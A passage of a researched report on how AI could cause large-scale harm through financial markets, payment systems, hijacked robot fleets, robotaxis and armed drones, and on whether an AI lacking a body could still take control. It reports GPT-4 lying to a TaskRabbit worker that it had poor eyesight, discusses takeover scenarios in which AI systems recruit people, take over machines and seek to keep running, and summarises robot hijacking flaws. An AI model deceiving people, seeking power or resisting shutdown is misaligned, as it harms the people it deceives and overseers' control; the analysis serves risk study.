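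Neither case involved AI that learns, and each did less lasting damage than the $1 billion in the state laws, but both are useful evidence about barriers. Regulators have since added price limits for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. These changes have had mixed results. On August 24, 2015, the limits on individual shares caused nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, which are difficult to price when some of the shares are not trading. On March 16, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the whole market stopped for 15 minutes just after opening, and the index still closed 12% lower. A halt works well when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared, but it can't do much when investors have a good reason to sell.

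### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

Herding means many traders doing the same thing at the same time. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, tested for a narrower version, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with language models.

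In the experiment, an asset's price starts at 50, and if an event has changed the asset's value, it is worth either 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so informed traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the dealer who sets the price thinks it unlikely that anyone has real information, so the price moves too slowly and informed traders can do better by copying earlier traders.

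| Version | Traders | Followed own signal | Herded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | Professionals | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | AI models | 61.0% | 0% |
| Price moves too slowly | Professionals | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Price moves too slowly | AI models | 97.4% | 0% |
| Price moves too slowly | AI models with guidance on maximising profit | 18.7% | 47.4% |

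The figures are from slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June. The rest of the decisions were mostly mixtures, such as acting on one signal but not the other. The models herded less than people in both versions. When they did trade against their own signal, they went against the market.

This was partly a mistake by the models. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, which put the value at 70 if the news was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have bought on good news and sold on bad. A trader who also considered the earlier trades would have valued the asset at 96 or 83 and bought either way. Once Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on maximising profit, they herded in nearly half of their decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A bank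 or hedge fund would very likely give its models similar guidance. Such herding is rational for each trader, but it can concentrate sales and make prices overshoot.

A second limitation, which seems more important, is that each trader in the experiment had a separate private signal, whereas a thousand copies of one model in real markets may all read the same news. These traders could then all sell at once without imitating each other. If each acted on its signal 97% of the time, the correlation between their trades would be close to 1. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study this problem. There is some evidence that it is real. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* that language models' behaviour in laboratory markets varied less than people's.

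Models can also share odd weaknesses. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the colours were reversed, they did so only 50.8% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. Banks are unlikely to make this particular mistake, but a less obvious weakness could cause a common-mode failure, in which every firm with the same models is affected on the same day.

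Using a variety of models would help, but perhaps not enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that different models can still herd if they watch one another, so their surroundings need to be independent as well as their designs. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models financial analysts who make recommendations in turn and increasingly rely on one shared AI signal. The shared signal makes a run of identical recommendations more likely. There is also an offsetting effect, which makes sense if later analysts know about the shared source and give earlier recommendations less weight, because five recommendations based on one AI signal are little better evidence than one.

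### Bubbles in simulated markets

A crash often follows a bubble, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth because buyers expect them to keep rising. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models produce bubbles in a simple market where six agents forecast a price over 50 rounds. The asset pays 3 per round and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The price in each round is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above the asset's worth is almost right.

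The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In the original experiment with people, five of six markets had a bubble. The researchers tested 15 models in markets where all six agents used the same model. Four models produced a bubble in every run, one did in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Most of the models were steadier than people, but the most capable ones did not all behave alike.

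When six different models shared a market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, some after 25 calm rounds, even though only two of the six were prone to bubbles on their own. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept the price at or near 60 when trading with copies of themselves. When placed among five bubble-prone agents, they also started at 60 but soon switched to following the trend because it earned them more. A regulator who had tested either model only with copies of itself would have concluded that it stabilised prices.

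Earlier experiments had been more reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), for example, the AI traders kept prices near the asset's real value. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such results may come from a lack of variety among the agents. But their own market is also artificial, since its agents make forecasts without risking borrowed money. All the models tested are also now old.

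AI may also make markets less stable by removing human inertia. People often fail to act on their expectations because they are busy or reluctant to change their investments. An investor who worries about a crash for a week before selling gives the market a week to absorb the news. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which simulates a market of only AI traders, found that they act on their expectations more reliably than people do. The paper also suggests writing stabilising rules into the traders' instructions, a remedy that would not work on people.

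### Trading algorithms that collude

AI traders could also coordinate without anyone telling them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that are given an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell. Large orders reveal this information and move the price against the trader, so the group earns most if everyone trades cautiously. But each trader can gain by trading a little more than the others.

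The algorithms could not communicate, but they still learned to hold back. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, they averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations when there was little random trading, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues found two reasons. In quiet markets, the algorithms learned to respond to large price moves by trading aggressively, which punishes cheating. In noisy markets, the cause was what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck, so the algorithm avoided such orders and never learned that they were profitable on average.

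Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. That is a fair objection to the word, but other investors lose the same money either way. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether trading algorithms punish cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. In their main trading test, the learning algorithms traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, but the rival did not react at all and the cheating trader gained, so the caution was a learned habit that nobody enforced. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they prompted to trade but did not train, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

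Collusion mainly moves money from some investors to others, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it could contribute to one. Dou and colleagues found that collusion makes markets less liquid, which means that an order of a given size moves the price further. The correlated sales described above would then do more damage.

### Runs on funds and banks

A bank run occurs when many depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. It can destroy a sound bank, because the bank has to sell long-term loans quickly at low prices to pay them. Faster runs are harder to stop. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 found that customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and that the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next. Frightened people using phones carried out that run, but AI agents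 that manage cash for companies and households could withdraw it in minutes, at night, and from several banks at once.

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied how AI investors behave in such a situation. Their model has 50 investors in a fund, 30 of whom can leave early and take $1 each. The return from staying depends on how strong the fund's investments are, and it falls with each early withdrawal because the fund has to sell assets at a loss. With fairly strong investments, staying pays $1.40 if nobody leaves and about $0.92 if the other 29 do. The better choice therefore depends on what the others do.

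Algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but they withdrew too often when the fund had some chance of failing completely. A few total losses during training made them avoid staying invested even when staying was better on average. Language models handled this risk correctly because they worked out the average payoff from the description. But copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different expectations about one another, so nobody could predict how many would withdraw. The copies became more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength.

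Anand and colleagues think their findings also apply to bank runs. The finding about learning algorithms calls for some caution, because each algorithm practised 500,000 times and no real investor has seen that many runs. A company would more plausibly train an algorithm on ordinary market data, which contain very few runs. Cecchetti and colleagues see a danger in training on past data too, because the resulting models tend to underestimate rare disasters and could lead banks to take the same excessive risks.

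Governments have strong defences against runs. Deposit insurance gives most customers no reason to withdraw, and a central bank can lend almost any amount to a sound bank that is short of cash. It can also buy assets that nobody else wants. These tools work just as well when software starts the panic, provided officials can act fast enough. Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that the existing tools are broadly sufficient for AI, with some adjustments, such as better trading halts and changes to how much capital and cash institutions must hold.

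### Shared suppliers and attacks on payment systems

Money from a central bank is much less useful if the computers that record and transfer it have stopped working. The card networks Visa and Mastercard carry a large share of retail payments. Central banks run the systems for large transfers between banks. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee that each gets what the other owes. They are so important to some markets that Cecchetti and colleagues describe them as parts of the system that cannot be allowed to fail.

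AI adds another layer of shared suppliers. Thousands of companies use models from a handful of developers, and few new developers can afford to compete with them. If a bank's fraud checks, customer service and trading all depend on one outside model, an outage could affect all three, and competing banks that use the model might lose the same services at the same time. A faulty update can cause such an outage without any attack, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Financial regulators have little power over the supplier, since AI developers are not financial institutions and most are outside the European Union.

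A bank can reduce this danger by keeping a second supplier or a simpler system as a backup, but the backup only helps if it doesn't rely on the same model or cloud company as the main system. Backups cost money every year and may never be needed, so banks have an incentive to keep too few. Falling prices for AI services could make this worse if they lead banks to dismantle the older systems they would need in an emergency.

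Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern in an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked authorities to support the safe release of advanced models and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers can recover from a cyberattack (FSB, 2026). Cecchetti and colleagues had also warned of AI-enabled attacks on payment systems and clearing houses.

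This emphasis seems right, given how much better AI models have become at breaking into networks. An attacker who only took a payment system offline would cause a serious but probably temporary disruption. Corrupting the records would be worse, because banks would not know who owned what and might refuse to pay one another until they did. They could restore an earlier copy, but would then have to reconstruct every payment made since. Payment systems also depend on cryptography, so their owners have another reason to replace the methods in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses. No AI-enabled attack is known to have taken a major payment system offline or corrupted its records. Large banks also spend far more on security than the small waterworks that attackers have hit.

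Misinformation could be a cheaper way to attack a bank. Cecchetti and colleagues mention that a convincing fake video could start a run. Such a video would work best against a bank that people already doubted, and a quick denial from the central bank might stop the run. But if AI agents moved deposits automatically in response to news, the money could be gone before the denial came out.

The FSB's June 2026 consultation lists 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, including more human oversight for more autonomous systems, cyber exercises that include AI, and plans for losing an AI supplier. The practices cover AI agents as well as older systems, but they are voluntary and mainly for individual firms. A bank can follow all 12 and still unknowingly sell the same bonds as every other bank, because only a regulator with data from many firms can check how closely their trades match.

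### The boom in AI investment

Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, chips and data centres, and they could lose much of the money if profits disappoint. This risk comes from investment in AI and would exist even if every AI system worked exactly as its users wanted, just as railway shares could ruin investors in the nineteenth century without any trains crashing. Limits on borrowing would help prevent such losses, but making models safer would not. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore mention high valuations only in a footnote, as an additional risk.

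Technology shares have fallen a long way before. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, after the dot-com boom in internet shares. An index of chip makers fell by about 36% in 2022. Both times, investors sold for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing profits or rising interest rates, and neither fall required AI traders to behave badly.

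How much such a fall damages the wider economy depends largely on debt. A pension fund that owns chip shares outright can lose a quarter of their value and wait for a recovery. The fund in the earlier example, which held five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, would lose all its own money after a 20% fall, and its lenders would bear any further loss. Bailey therefore warned in his letter that AI-related optimism, high valuations, a market concentrated in a few companies and increased borrowing to buy shares could together amplify a fall.

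Nine months earlier, Federal Reserve officials had been calmer. Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025) reported that Vice Chair Philip Jefferson saw none of the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble, although he and Governor Lisa Cook promised to watch the sector's debt. The dot-com collapse led to only a mild recession in the United States, so even a collapse that deep need not be a catastrophe.

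The boom could still make AI trading more dangerous. If trading firms use similar models, bad news about AI companies could lead them all to sell the same few shares, which now make up a large part of many people's savings. A fall that began because investors were disappointed would then spread faster because the models reacted alike, and it might be very difficult to work out afterwards how much the investors and the models had each contributed.

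### Deaths from financial crises

Financial crises kill people indirectly, but total deaths can fall at the same time. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014), in *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America*, estimated that the recession after 2008 led to at least 10,000 additional suicides. However, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024), in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, found that American death rates fell by about 0.5% for each percentage point that the recession added to local unemployment, partly because air pollution fell.

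Poor countries have less protection. Friedman and Schady (2013), in *How many infants likely died in Africa as a result of the 2008–2009 global financial crisis?*, estimated roughly 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. The estimate is based on how infant deaths have followed national income in the past, not on a count of deaths, but it suggests that most of the victims of a crisis that began in American mortgages may have been children in poor countries.

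An AI system would have to cause a recession on the scale of 2008 to have an effect similar to tens of thousands of deaths, which would pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The brief flash crash of 2010 came nowhere near that. A long failure of payments could kill more directly, if people couldn't buy food or medicine and hospitals couldn't pay their suppliers. Cash, shop credit and emergency rationing would help for a while, though less in countries where few people still carry cash.

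## Harm through robots, vehicles and drones

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles objects under computer control. This includes driverless cars and many drones, along with factory arms and walking machines. An AI system that attacks a waterworks has to do damage through equipment installed for another purpose, but a robot can injure people directly.

The harm a group of robots could do depends on their number, strength and mobility, and on who can command them remotely. So far, the most numerous civilian robots either stay in one place or are too weak to kill anyone, and there are few heavy, mobile ones.

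### How many machines exist

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms fixed to the floor, often behind a fence whose gate cuts the power when it opens. The larger ones can lift a car body. A hacked arm could kill a worker within its reach or wreck a production line, but it could not move around to attack people elsewhere.

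Consumers buy far more robots than factories do, almost 34.2 million in 2025 according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most were household machines such as vacuum cleaners, which move freely and often connect to the internet but can do little physical harm beyond tripping someone. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for moving goods.

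Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, make about three-quarters of the world's supply, so a flaw in either company's robots could affect a large part of it.

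Driverless taxis are fewer still but much more dangerous, since each is a car moving among pedestrians. Waymo, the largest American operator, had roughly 4,000 in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its cars gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An attacker who turned all 4,000 cars against people at once would reach the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths if one car in 80 killed someone. A fleet therefore needs better protection than the danger from any single car would suggest. Nobody is publicly known to have taken control of the driving in a robotaxi fleet.

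### How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

Robots of the same model usually share their software and often other systems, so a single attack or fault could affect many of them. If a manufacturer puts the same cryptographic key (a secret number that a machine can use to recognise its owner) in every unit, anyone who extracts it from one robot has it for all of them. Manufacturers also send out software updates, and a faulty or malicious one could change thousands of machines overnight. Many robots take commands through the manufacturer's cloud service, which may be able to reach every unit that is online.

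Shark's robot vacuums had a weakness of the last kind. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that a researcher found the digital certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. He took control of a second vacuum he had bought for the test. Over 24 hours he also saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, about 674,000 of which gave a response linked to the command feature. He did not try to control those machines, so it is uncertain how many he could have hijacked. The company fixed the flaw centrally, in its cloud service, by July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

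Driverless cars can also cause trouble when they lose their connection to the cloud. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan, where it had more than 1,000, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a lost connection with the cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. Other drivers rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Baidu had not published a detailed explanation of the cause when it partly resumed service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

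Stopping is sensible when a single car's software can't handle a situation, but it is much worse when a hundred cars do it on a city's main roads. It also helps attackers, who might be able to block roads just by interrupting a fleet's communications, without the deep software access they would need to steer the cars. A power cut had already stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco the previous December. The people most likely to die because of such a stoppage would be those in ambulances stuck behind the cars.

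China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft national standard now requires a car to rely on its own computers when communication or remote help fails. That would remove one shared point of failure, but the cars would still share the software that makes the decision.

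### The flaws in Unitree's robots

Unitree sells relatively cheap walking robots to laboratories, companies and police forces. Researchers can afford them too, so they have examined Unitree's robots more closely than most. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that the company had installed an apparent backdoor in its Go1 robot dog, through which outsiders could watch customers around the world.

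In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the wireless connection for setting up a new robot relied on encryption keys that were built into the software and had become public. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use those keys to take complete control of a robot. That robot could then find others nearby and take them over in the same way, without the attacker's help.

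Unitree responded poorly. The researchers first contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July. It did not say publicly that it had completed most of the fixes until after they had disclosed the flaw.

A second disclosure, in August 2026, concerned the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for research and education. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found two separate ways to take full control of the robot. One relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which would help any registered user recover a robot's secret key without checking whether the user owned that robot. Laflamme showed that one hijacked G1 could attack another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other models.

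This time Unitree cooperated. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company paid Laflamme a reward and added the missing ownership check before he published his findings, and that he called the collaboration close to ideal. New robot software released on September 1 reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it himself.

How far such an attack could spread depends on how close together the robots are. In the cascade model from the first section, *r* is the average number of unprotected robots that each hijacked robot reaches. It could be well above 1 in a warehouse where dozens stand close together, but Bluetooth usually has a range of no more than tens of metres, so *r* drops to nearly zero at the edge of the site. An attack through the cloud isn't limited by distance. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a 2025 hacker congress,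 described using a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. This seems more worrying than the robot-to-robot attack, though that one received more attention.

The physical danger is still modest. A G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and Laflamme warned that an attacker who disabled its collision detection could seriously hurt a child. Someone who controlled every humanoid sold so far would have well under a few hundred thousand small machines, scattered over many countries, with batteries that last a few hours. A robot inside a hazardous plant could do more harm, because it can operate or damage the equipment around it. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) notes that Britain's Sellafield nuclear site already uses four-legged robots to reduce workers' exposure during decommissioning.

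Other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix for them. The paper also reports the first results from an open database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 65.5% describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login. Only 49.8% had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The database's compilers judged that 31.8% could seriously affect physical safety. Since researchers choose which robots to examine, these percentages describe known flaws and are weak evidence of how secure a typical robot is.

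### Robots that plan with language models

Engineers used to specify most of a robot's movements in advance. Many newer robots accept instructions in ordinary language, such as "clear the table". A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, receives the instruction and a picture from the robot's camera and produces a list of steps. Control software or a second model turns each step into motor movements, and the vision-language model then receives a new picture showing what has changed. In some robots, a single vision-language-action model turns the picture and instruction directly into movements.

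A robot whose planner mistakes a hot glass hob for a worktop may put a plastic tray on it and start a fire, even if its motors work perfectly. Limits on speed and force would not prevent this, because they protect people from collisions and cannot detect that a tray is in a dangerous place. People can also cause such errors deliberately. Recorded Future cites research in which misleading text in the surroundings steered AI-driven cars and drones.

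Researchers have measured how often these planners fail, mostly in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench (Yin and colleagues, updated 2025) gave robots 750 household tasks, many of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the dangerous instructions that spelled out what to do. IS-Bench (Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 161 scenarios with 388 risks to test whether robots take precautions against dangers that arise during a harmless task. The planners, which included versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, often neglected these precautions. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they then often failed to finish the task.

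Language models have also performed poorly at controlling robots. In Andon Labs' Butter-Bench (2025), they controlled a real wheeled robot on simple office errands. The best models completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones handle long tasks far better, so today's best planners probably fail less often. The 10% refusal rate is also less worrying given that a person who asks a robot to do something dangerous in their own kitchen may know what they are doing. Robots with a narrow job can be very reliable. Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

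A larger number of robots will make more planning errors, but the errors won't necessarily be more catastrophic. Suppose 50,000 household robots, spread over thousands of towns, each do 100 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong. That makes 50 dangerous errors a day, which fire brigades could deal with much as they deal with ordinary kitchen fires. A disaster would require many robots to make the same error at about the same time, for example after an update that made all of them misjudge hot hobs. Manufacturers can guard against this by sending each update to a few hundred robots first and waiting a week before updating the rest.

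### Armed drones and swarms

Armies have large numbers of mobile machines built to kill. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. A pilot steers these small aircraft through a video link, usually to crash them and the explosives they carry into a target. The planned budget was about $2.6 billion, or less than $600 per drone.

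The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such weapons could kill on a mass scale once they no longer need pilots. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said that a shipping container could hold a million small autonomous weapons, which someone could launch all at once. An army attacking with 10,000 piloted drones simultaneously needs about 10,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If software finds and attacks the targets, a handful of people could launch the same attack. Autonomous weapons could also select victims by age, sex or uniform and leave buildings standing, so they might appeal to someone who wants to kill or drive out a particular group.

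Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how much work a coordinated strike still takes. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them from lorries near several airfields. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot and the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. The targets were relatively easy to hit because they were large bombers parked in the open.

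Drones also fail often. At the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones do not reach their targets. Jamming cuts some off from their pilots, and bad weather, nets and poor visibility stop others. An army can accept a high failure rate when each drone is cheap. Despite the failures, Watling and Reynolds credited small drones with 60% to 70% of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

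AI is already helping drones cope with jamming. In many newer drones, the pilot chooses a target and software follows it over the last few hundred metres, so the drone can continue its attack even if it loses its link to the pilot. Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This makes each pilot more effective, but a pilot is still needed to choose the target. Searching a city and choosing people to kill would be harder for software than following a vehicle that somebody has already picked out.

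In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only ground robots and aerial drones, with no soldiers on the spot. It was the first recorded assault of this kind in the war, according to Recorded Future. The assault is good evidence that machines can replace infantry in some attacks. But such robots normally have human operators somewhere behind the lines, so it is weak evidence that machines can do this without people.

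The United Nations monitoring mission in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. The death toll is nearly eight times the state laws' threshold of 50, but it came from many separate attacks over more than three years. No publicly known attack has used thousands of drones that chose their own human targets.

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official who studies autonomous weapons, rejected the mass-killing scenario. He thought governments had little reason to mass-produce tiny weapons for killing civilians, terrorists would struggle to get thousands of them, and defenders would find countermeasures, some as simple as netting. The war in Ukraine has weakened his point about supply, since factories now make millions of small armed drones, largely from commercial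 parts. His point about countermeasures has held up better because nets and jammers stop many drones at the front, though a city that expected no attack would have few of either.

Autonomous drones may add little to a large state's capacity to kill, because bombs and artillery can already kill thousands. They would matter more to a small state or an armed group with no air force. If such a group launched 10,000 autonomous drones and nine in ten failed, the rest could still kill about a thousand people. The group would have to store, transport and launch the drones without being discovered, which currently seems a bigger obstacle than their price.

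Armed swarms could also cause an accident. If every drone uses the same software to recognise targets, one mistake, such as taking buses for troop carriers, could occur in all of them at once. If each drone had its own pilot, some of the pilots would probably notice the mistake. An army that has removed the pilots to avoid jamming may also have no way to call the drones back.

### The objection that AI has no body

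In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a large population of capable AI systems could take control from humans even if they controlled no robots at the start. In his account, they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and take over existing machines. He was answering the common objection that an AI system could never take control because it exists only as software.

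People already act on instructions from strangers. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help, to solve a puzzle meant to keep software out of a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had helped it with parts of the task, and solving a puzzle is trivial, so the test is evidence only that software can hire people. Someone asked to do something obviously dangerous would have more reason to refuse or call the police. But an AI system could divide a harmful project into harmless-looking jobs, much as criminal organisations do.

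Sienicki and Sienicki also treat access as one of several conditions that have to combine. More resources or continued operation may help an AI system reach its goal, whatever that goal is. They add that this does not mean every capable system will seek power. Lacking a body would limit a power-seeking system that had few permissions, but it would do little to limit one that already managed a company's staff, money and machines.

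A better version of the objection is that an AI system trying to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill or disable the people who maintain it, because it would still need them afterwards. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People operate the power stations, mine the metals and repair the cables. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has about nine workers per robot.

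This reason protects people only from a system that plans ahead correctly and cares about its own survival. It does not protect them from a person who uses AI to cause destruction, or from a system that pursues a short-term goal and miscalculates. It also offers little protection from permanent disempowerment, because an AI system that controlled wages and orders would have a human workforce and might not need robots.

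### How fast robots could replace human labour

An AI system that could build and repair its own machines would no longer depend on people in this way. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, but from a very small base. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that they rose by nearly 300% in a year. The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. These forecasts imply annual growth of about 70% and 90%, respectively. Even under the higher forecast, the world would have around 2.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030, or roughly one for every 3,400 people.

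Many existing humanoids also do little useful work. The federation's secretary general said that research institutions and companies seeking AI training data had bought many of those sold in 2025. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. The federation adds that humanoids often need a remote operator, which limits what they can do without people and gives hackers another connection to attack.

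In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that growth could become much faster if AI took over the design and management of factories. Human workers would at first follow detailed instructions from AI systems. Later, robots would build most of the next generation of robots, and their number might initially double in about a year. At that rate, 100,000 humanoids would become 3.6 billion, roughly the size of the world's workforce, in about 15 years. If the number doubled every six months, this would take less than eight years.

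The stock of industrial robots, by comparison, took about seven years to double, and the federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029. Doubling every year would require the same growth in motors, batteries, chips, metals and electricity, and a shortage of any one would slow robot production. Existing car factories could switch to making robots, but mines and chip factories can't be built in six months with present methods. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to find ways around some of these shortages. That is plausible, but much of the delay comes from construction, testing and permits, where better ideas help less.

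Robots also need to be repaired and replaced. If a robot lasts five years, a workforce of a million robots needs 200,000 replacements a year just to stay the same size, as well as technicians to fix breakdowns. The federation lists high maintenance costs among the main obstacles to humanoids today. An AI system that lost its human workers would soon lose its hardware too, unless robots could do this work themselves and also keep the power stations and chip factories running.

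## How failures spread from one sector to others

Robots, banks, hospitals and waterworks all depend on outside services, especially electricity and communications, and many of them use the same products. Both cascades and common-mode failures can therefore affect several sectors, though most incidents stay within one. When attackers hit Minnesota's waterworks or France's supermarkets, nearly everything around them kept working, so staff could phone for help, drive to the site and order spare parts.

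Several failures generally combine into a catastrophe only if they overlap in time and use up the capacity to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki describe disturbances that people could manage separately but that do more damage together because each weakens the response to the others. For example, if a winter storm hit during a cyberattack on substations, the same electricians would be needed for both.

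### What each system needs from the others

Electricity is the most important sector in the spread of failures. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* lists telecommunications, finance, health care and transport among the sectors that rely on it heavily. The grid also depends on other sectors. Its operators need communications to coordinate a restart, many power stations need cooling water, and repair crews need fuel and open roads.

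Batteries, generators and stored supplies keep each system going for a while after it loses the others. The figures below are planning targets, and real backups may run out sooner or last longer. They come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Dutch central bank, the International Energy Agency, the Joint Commission (which accredits American hospitals) and waterworks standards shared by ten American states in and around the Great Lakes.

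| System | What it needs from others | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Communications, fuel, cooling water | 7 days of diesel for a nuclear plant's safety systems (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) |
| Communications | Electricity, generator fuel | 8 hours at mobile phone masts, 24 hours at exchanges (FCC) |
| Payments | Electricity, communications | 3 days of cash at home (Dutch central bank) |
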